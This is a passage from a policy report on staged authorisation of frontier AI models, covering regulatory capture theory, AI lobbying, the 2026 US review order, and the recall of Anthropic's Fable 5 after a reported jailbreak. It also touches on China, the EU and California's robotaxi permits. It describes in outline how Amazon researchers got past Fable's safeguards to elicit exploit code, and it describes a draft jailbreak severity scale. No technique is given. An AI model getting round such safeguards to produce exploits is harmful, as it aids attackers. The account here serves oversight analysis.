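Callander warns that early entrants to a market can use their political influence against competitors as well as regulators, by lobbying for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants then copy that approach to avoid trouble, and better alternatives may never be tried. Under staged authorisation, the first firm to hold an interim approval could help write the tests for everyone else, and it would have an incentive to recommend benchmarks on which its own product does well.

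In the 1930s, RCA, which dominated American AM radio, told regulators that FM would interfere with AM networks and with television. The regulators could not test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade. RCA eventually captured much of the benefit.

A capped release also gives trusted partners early access to a model that their competitors cannot yet use. A bank that can search its software for flaws three weeks before other banks has an advantage, and so does a developer that can offer its customers such a head start. Partners therefore have reasons to support the developer, and perhaps to want the cap to stay in place. If the developer proposes the partners, it can favour customers whose support it wants.

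### What regulators can learn from lobbying

Lobbying also gives regulators information they would otherwise lack. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, ask when a regulator can believe what firms tell it. In their model, an established firm earns money from an existing product, and several firms, including that one, have developed versions of a new technology. The firms know how good each version is, but the regulator must decide whether to allow the technology at all without knowing this. If it allows the technology, the firm with the best version takes the whole market.

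The newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. A newcomer with the best version will recommend approval even if the technology is worse for society than the existing product, so the regulator learns little from its recommendation. The established firm is more credible because approval would end its current profits. It recommends approval only if it would win the new market with something better than it already sells, so the regulator can trust that recommendation. If it doesn't recommend approval, the technology may be bad, or a rival may have the best version.

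Suppose that each firm's version has a 50% chance of beating the existing product, and that a cautious regulator approves only if the established firm recommends it. With *n* firms, the chance of a recommendation is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/*n*:

| Number of firms | Chance that some version beats the existing product | Chance that the established firm recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
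| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More competition makes a good product more likely, but it also makes the regulator less likely to learn about it. Callander and Li suggest several ways to reduce this problem, such as delaying competition so that the established firm has a reason to tell the regulator about the product, or letting that firm buy the one with the best version. Their results are hard to reconcile with Callander's later hope that a divided AI industry would reveal more of what it knows through lobbying. Rivals may well expose each other's exaggerations, but firms in the model cannot prove anything.

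A firm whose interim approval is about to lapse is in much the same position as the newcomers. It will have nothing if the regulator refuses, so it will ask for conversion whatever it has learned. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the request itself, but it may learn a great deal from the records behind it. Callander and Li exclude cases in which firms can supply hard evidence or regulators can run small experiments, and an interim approval is meant to create such a case. If the firm has to hand over complete, checkable records of use, the regulator depends less on the firm's opinions.

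### Why large firms can win without influence

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows how a regulator can approve big companies' products faster than small companies' even when industry has not captured it, though observers often take this pattern as a sign of capture. In the paper's model, producers have no political influence, and the agency reviews a stream of products while trying to protect its reputation for safety. It watches evidence of harm accumulate and approves a product once the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage and the value of waiting to learn more.

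Established firms still do better, for reasons that Carpenter sets out separately:

- *Familiarity.* A firm that submits many products is better known to the agency, which therefore has less to gain from waiting. This can speed up approval even for firms whose safety reputation is below average, because the agency at least knows what to expect.
- *Early entry.* When patients with a disease have no treatment, they press the agency hard for the first one. Later products face less pressure and wait longer, even if they are better.
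- *Tolerance of delay.* A long review can ruin a start-up and barely affect a large company.

As an example of the first of these, suppose that a regulator wants evidence worth 30,000 clean transfers before it converts the payment software's approval. If the firm's earlier products are similar enough to count for 20,000, the firm needs only 10,000 more, while a newcomer needs all 30,000. An honest regulator would rightly treat the two firms differently.

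Carpenter points out that the two explanations can reinforce each other, since a large firm that also has political influence gains from both. His result means that a list of winners is not enough to prove influence, but he does not argue that capture is rare.

### What AI companies spent in 2025 and 2026

AI companies' lobbying grew quickly over this period. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and OpenAI's for-profit company $620,000. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million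 that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three figures above add up to only $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae attributes to the companies' different accounting methods, but spending clearly rose either way. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all industries in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

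Most of this lobbying did not concern approvals. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter covered export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's lobbying was more closely related. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that the company lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and on safety oversight, and contacted the White House and the Commerce Department, among others. The Commerce Department houses the centre that tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, so OpenAI was lobbying the department that examined its products. This is ordinary in Washington and doesn't show that the lobbying changed a result.

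Companies and their executives spent much more on elections. Two networks of political committees dominated the spending. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries alone. They spent $21.3 million of that on one Democratic primary in New York, which Alex Bores, who had designed the state's AI law, lost.

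The victory was expensive for the winning side. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Brockman backed out of a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. The networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general election races.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its allies lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina despite spending more than $4 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the winning candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, who then publicly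 supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good.

This record partly contradicts the bleakest version of Callander's race. The industry had money, but it was politically divided and the public was unsympathetic. The network favouring stricter rules spent more on campaigns, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Public First is also funded by people with an interest in an AI company, and stricter rules can burden that company's rivals. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, and a spokesman for Leading the Future noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that cannot elect the candidates it supports may therefore still be able to stop a government from tightening the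 conditions of an approval.

### Who saw the unpublished review rules

Consultation may matter more than campaign money, because a few companies can help design the tests they will face. By the beginning of August 2026, the US government had finished the voluntary review framework that the June executive order called for, but decided not to publish it. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law blog, wrote that officials had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the official briefing that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the draft changed substantially, but they suggest very different levels of company influence.

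*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies and developers of open-source models were generally left out of conversations about the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that excluded companies would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the rules. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

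*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would spare cheaper open models from review. This should help many of the developers who were not consulted, so it does not look like a simple case of large firms burdening small ones. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open-source AI, did have staff in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The exemption might reflect Nvidia's influence, or a sensible judgement that weaker models need less scrutiny.

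The choice of trusted partners is equally hard to judge. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and related records, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which lists 28 messages to AI companies between June and September that identified trusted partners. The government said the partners came from confidential customer lists it had received. Organisations therefore seem to get early access by being customers of a large AI company, which could help that company sell its products. Nothing in the index shows that any company lobbied for a place or that officials turned anyone down.

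### How to tell influence from information

A regulator can first ask whether a firm would have sent the same message if the facts had been different. Suppose that 30% of products are unsafe. If every firm requests conversion to full authorisation, the chance that a product is unsafe, given a request, is still 30%. If half of the firms with unsafe products withdraw and all other firms make the request, that chance falls to about 18%. Firms' requests are more believable when firms sometimes admit failure, so a regulator should make admitting failure easier, for example by letting a firm withdraw a product early without penalty.

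Information is easier to distinguish from advocacy when others can check the claim. A log of every transfer is information regardless of who submits it, while a statement that customers love the product is closer to advocacy. When OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments, it may have told officials which tests work, which they need to know, or asked for tests that its models would pass. The public cannot tell which it did, because lobbying filings list the topics and offices contacted but not what anyone argued.

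Outsiders can learn more by comparing decisions with rules written beforehand, because without those rules any decision can be made to look reasonable. If a permit provides for revocation at the fourth mistake and the regulator leaves it in force after the sixth, the regulator should have to explain what new evidence justified the change.

Comparisons between firms are also useful if they allow for Carpenter's explanations. If familiarity is the reason for faster approvals, the advantage should depend on how much relevant evidence a firm has built up, and a small firm should gain it as its record grows. If influence is the reason, then among firms with similar records, those with more spending and contacts should be approved faster, and the pattern should change when the people in power do. Distinguishing the two requires many decisions, and governments have so far made only a few about frontier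 AI.

### Remedies

*Automatic lapse* means that an interim approval ends on a set date unless the regulator converts it. If a lapse always stopped expansion after an inconclusive trial, the value in the worked example would rise from 53.5 − 106*q* to 53.5 − 96*q*, a gain of only 2.5 when *q* is 25%. The larger benefit is probably that it pushes firms to produce evidence. In the model of Figueroa and colleagues, a firm that expects to lose the market without proof spends heavily on investigating its product, in some cases more than is good for society. But the effect depends on whether the threat is credible. In the simplified version above, the firm investigated only if the ban on unexamined products would hold at least 65% of the time. Automatic lapse would achieve little if legislators extended approvals whenever customers complained. This evidence is theoretical, though the record of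 overdue drug trials shows that firms do miss deadlines when they face few consequences.

*Bonds* are deposits that a firm forfeits if it breaks a condition. The earlier rule for stalling, *s* > *p*, suggests that a firm should lose one period's interim profit for each period it is late, so that even a firm sure of failure gains nothing by waiting. With a 5% cap and a full-market profit of 50, that is 2.5 per period, so a small cap allows a small bond. The firm should lose the money for missing or incomplete evidence, not for bad results, since Figueroa and colleagues' analysis implies that punishing firms for harms they discover makes them search less for harms. Large firms can post a deposit more easily than small ones, so bonds could strengthen the companies that are already ahead, though a deposit that rises with revenue would reduce this problem. The case for bonds in AI is based on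 this reasoning rather than on trials.

With *separate reviewers*, one group of officials would grant the interim approval and another would decide on conversion. Officials who let a product in may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake, and they will have spent months working with the firm. Callander's broader recommendation is an agency dedicated to AI that is harder for legislators to pressure, or at least clear authority for one existing agency, so that firms cannot shop around for a friendly one. He makes the plausible guess that finance might look different if the United States had created its consumer finance regulator before the abuses of the 2000s, but he concedes that industry could capture an independent agency. The 737 MAX, whose manufacturer approved most of its own design decisions, is better evidence for separating reviewers from the firm than for separating them from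 each other.

The first step is to make firms disclose every result to the regulator, so that they cannot show only the best ones. Publishing the data would then let rivals, researchers and customers check the regulator's reasoning. The US framework allows little of this outside scrutiny, since neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The government has good reason to keep the details of unfixed software flaws secret, but it could still publish the test standards, the pass marks, the number of serious failures and the reasons for each decision.

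Campaign finance, where US law already requires disclosure, provides evidence that openness restrains firms. Journalists could add up the spending against Bores because the committees had to report it, and OpenAI's employees could object because they knew who had paid. Brockman's cancelled $25 million is a single case and concerned donations, not safety data, but publicity changed what a powerful donor did within months, without a new rule or a regulator's decision.

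## How do governments now stage the release of general-purpose AI models?

The United States began staging the release of AI models without planning to. On its first day in January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that made AI companies submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) reported that as late as March 2026, the White House was asking Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI. By the end of June, officials were vetting the companies that could use a new OpenAI model, and two Anthropic models had been off the market for more than two weeks.

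### Mythos and the argument over an order

The change began in April, when Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners instead of the public. The preview version had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take a person 20 hours (Ball and Frazier, 2026, *Kicking the Tires*). The result was public, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

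In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the evaluations. The administration had renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 to signal less interest in safety and more in rapid development. Its main job hardly changed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

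Officials disagreed about how much further to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe", as medicines must be. The White House chief of staff soon softened this. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that Trump was due to announce an order on 21 May that gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. He postponed it after pressure from people in the technology industry, some of whom wanted a limit of 14 days, and signed a weaker version on 2 June.

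### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, sets out a process that developers can choose to join:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
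2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no standard that a model must meet for public release. In the terms used for medicines, there is an early stage but no conversion decision. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, although OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 as high-risk in biology and chemistry in its safety report.

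David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He also said officials meant the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in cyber ability, not to every new version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

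Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. The clause does not forbid the government from blocking a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, outside firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none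 of them found a universal jailbreak.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

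The government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail. The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit.

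If that is right, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable was dangerous. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that testers who look for a week will find some narrow way around the safeguards in 90% of well-protected models and in every badly protected one. A regulator who began with a 30% suspicion that Fable was badly protected should have raised it to only 32% after the report. If testers would find a universal jailbreak in 5% of well-protected models and half of badly protected ones, finding one in Fable would have raised the suspicion to 81%. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it tested, so others could check its claim. The government's letter contained nothing that outsiders could check.

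The recall led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to argue that the public was much safer on 1 July than on 11 June. The government did not have that comparison when it acted, and a short pause to obtain it could have been reasonable. The government could also have asked Anthropic to run the comparison while Fable stayed on sale, since fixing a narrow bypass that gave attackers nothing new could wait a few days.

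The government restored access in steps, starting on 26 June, when it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials were relying on a short list of partners to know who the users were.

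The episode also showed that the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so officials had no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion. Regulators could use such a scale as a trigger for action, as they use error counts for payment software, provided that someone other than the developers does the scoring.

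### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing the administration its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable shutdown. In the last week of June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

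OpenAI gave officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback on them. OpenAI's own earlier tests are the best public evidence about the model. In a test attacking the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so the company placed it below its "critical" level for cyber risk. During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The administration gave the go-ahead on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

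Officials have not told the public what CAISI learned in those 13 days, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests led to changes in the model. A preview that short, with about 20 hand-picked partners, cannot have revealed much about harms to the general public. It was probably more useful as a delay that gave CAISI time to test the model and defenders time to fix their software.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 also went beyond the order signed that month, which uses the partner stage to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Everyone outside the partner list had to wait for access until officials were satisfied. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the normal way to release a model. In mid-July, however, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cited two people who said the government had begun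 deciding which organisations get new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

### The August framework and the models since

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework required by the order was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Most of what the public knows about its content comes from leaks to Axios, which The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarised. Reviews cover the most capable closed models and exempt open-source ones. The government examines each model in a secure environment, and the developer's employees face limits on using it during the 30 days. The tests are classified.

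If the leak is accurate, these terms limit employees' use of the model, which the executive order does not do. Such a limit would remove some of the risk from internal use that remains during an ordinary delay. But it would also make the review much more expensive for a company that uses its newest model to write most of its code, which would give the company a reason not to volunteer.

It is unclear which later models have gone through these steps, because neither developers nor the government have to announce a review. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the summer's two cases were the beginning of a regular process, and they cannot compare how the government treats different companies.

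### The testing centre

CAISI had to do much of this work on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April, the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since. After Trump told federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

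The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the administration reportedly told it to stop days after Trump signed the June order. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The timing is unfortunate because the centre's findings had just begun to affect what people could buy.

The centre is also losing some of its distance from politics. On 12 October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the heads of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people told the Associated Press that closer contact with the president could bring the testers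 more influence and money. Others feared that officials would alter or bury findings to suit the industry. Outsiders could look for signs of this if the centre still published its findings.

The order does not name the centre. It puts the NSA in charge of the threshold and of deciding which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the NSA able to catch its mistakes. It proposes that the standards be checked by federally funded research centres, which already have security clearances and take no money from AI developers. It also proposes that the government publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

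### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It deals with how the companies watch their own models during training and after release. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out, each company promises four layers of control:

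- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The White House held an implementation meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

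The accord calls for roughly the kind of monitoring that an interim approval would need, but the results go to the company's board, not a regulator, and no decision about a model depends on them. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method, so two audits may not be comparable. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn them into law later. Trump also set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which has 120 days from early October, or until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

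### Does the United States now license AI models?

The White House denies that developers need its permission to release a model. After Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release is entirely up to the company, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. This position has some support, since no statute requires a developer to wait, OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and the companies have commercial reasons to want a government check. Ball and Frazier pointed out in May that no developer wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping federal tests.

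When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the end of the export controls on Fable, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, also says that the country has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules.

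Whether government review is really voluntary depends on what would happen to a developer that refused, and no public case settles that. Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch and lost the model anyway. Its case therefore doesn't show that officials punish companies for refusing, but it does show that taking part offers no protection. A developer might still reasonably volunteer to keep officials friendly, and the official denials would not change that.

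The critics are particularly worried about favouritism. One think tank gives the example of an administration giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholding it from the other party. The think tank offers no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic, the first developer whose models the government recalled, was already in court with the Defense Department over the department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Because the criteria are secret, even an honest official could not show that the recall and the dispute were unconnected.

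Opponents of pre-approval in any form think better rules would not solve the problem. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that once a release needs permission, technical decisions become political and developers compete for officials' favour. He adds that American firms would carry the burden while people could still download foreign models, and that reviews take too long, citing the five to nine years the aviation regulator takes to review a new aircraft. The last point has held up least well, since the GPT-5.6 review took 13 days. His point about foreign models is stronger because, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese model could reproduce the exploit that led to the recall. He recommends more money for CAISI, which most other camps also want.

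Anthropic and several of the critics want Congress to write the process into law. On the day its models were recalled, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. Such a process would suit a company that can afford compliance, but it is unusual for a company to call for one just after a recall. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override the restriction. It sees two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

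### What the law allows

In May, Ball and Frazier looked for a statute that would let the president compel developers to submit models for testing and did not find one. The most plausible was the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to require reports on safety tests. One part lets the government put defence contracts ahead of other orders, another lets it subsidise critical goods, and a third lets it gather information about industry, mainly by inspecting books and records. They concluded that none of these powers fits a compulsory examination of an AI model.

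Export controls let the US Commerce Department keep sensitive technology from foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the United States. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users cannot quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so an export order in effect forces it to withdraw the model from everyone. The government can therefore stop a model more easily than it can inspect one, which is a problem for staged authorisation because officials need evidence to decide whether a release should continue.

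Developers could also challenge such orders under the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring government permission before somebody can speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) quotes a free-speech group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which argues that people who build and use AI have the same protection. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) is a partial precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules,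 so the question stayed open. The government would probably argue that it was restricting what Fable can do to a computer, not what anyone can say. A judge might well accept that argument for a hacking tool but reject it for a limit on the opinions a model expresses.

Anthropic received a letter without specifics, whereas a company that loses its approval ordinarily receives reasons and can appeal. The executive order doesn't help, because under section 5 it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. De Mooy would require written reasons with only narrow redactions for national security, an appeal to another authority, and a fixed list of possible outcomes, from release without conditions to restriction under a named law. She argues that officials could do this without revealing secrets, since the government has long published the technical thresholds in its export rules for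 computer chips and encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified.

She also wants developers to be free to release a model if the review period runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas an interim approval lapses unless the firm proves its case. The rule is a sensible protection against officials who delay a decision. But with a testing centre as small as CAISSI, it could also let a dangerous model be released before anyone had examined it. It would be safer if the review period started only when the developer had given the testers everything they needed.

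Recalls are hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's controls, exempts those controls from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but those are slower and harder to win. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If a rule allows recalls of that length without early review by a judge, the agency's own judgement is the only real check, even if a court later finds that the agency was wrong.

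### China, India and the European Union

China has required approval since 2023. Under rules that took effect that August, a company must pass a security assessment and register any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Baidu, for example, limited its Ernie Bot to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, after the authorities had approved it. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a running list of registered services, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Products that only build on a registered model go through a lighter local procedure.

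China's pass marks are public, unlike the American ones. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a developer puts at least 1,000 questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The last requirement is useful because it stops a company from passing by refusing everything. But the test checks ordinary content, much of it political, and because it tolerates up to 10% unacceptable answers, it could not detect the rare, severe harms that worry American officials. China's system is also closer to a one-off licence than to staged authorisation, because a service passes before its public launch and its expansion does not depend on what officials learn from its use.

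On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit approval before offering Indian users AI models that were still unreliable or under test. Start-ups and investors objected, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it with one that asked for labels instead. The first advisory did not set criteria for approval, so companies would not have known how to get it.

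In the European Union, a developer does not need permission to release a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, and then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

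The EU therefore has a clear power to revoke but no interim stage before it. In the earlier worked example, a full release was worth about a ninth as much as a small trial, and it became a loss if there was a 10% chance that the regulator would fail to end it. The Commission's legal powers are much better defined than the Commerce Department's, but by the time it can use them, a model may have millions of European users who would object to losing it.

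The Commission also depends on others for early information. Castro mentions that European officials were frustrated at being left out of some tests of frontier models. Conner lists another open question, which is whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, European evaluators could start only when everyone else gets the model.

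## What have step-by-step permits for self-driving cars shown?

Self-driving cars have the longest record of staged authorisation of any AI system. California has issued permits to test them since 2014, and in October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of one of the two leading companies. Officials can also count the cars and their crashes, so the record includes measured rates of harm.

### California's ladder

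California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself. A company first needs a permit to test with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over. It needs a second permit to test without a safety driver and a third to deploy, meaning to offer the vehicles to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers, and it allows fares under its deployment permits but not its pilot permits. The testing permits work much like interim approvals, and the deployment permits like the full approvals that follow.

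California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the department adopted in April 2026. A company must drive 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for vehicles over about 4.5 tonnes. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

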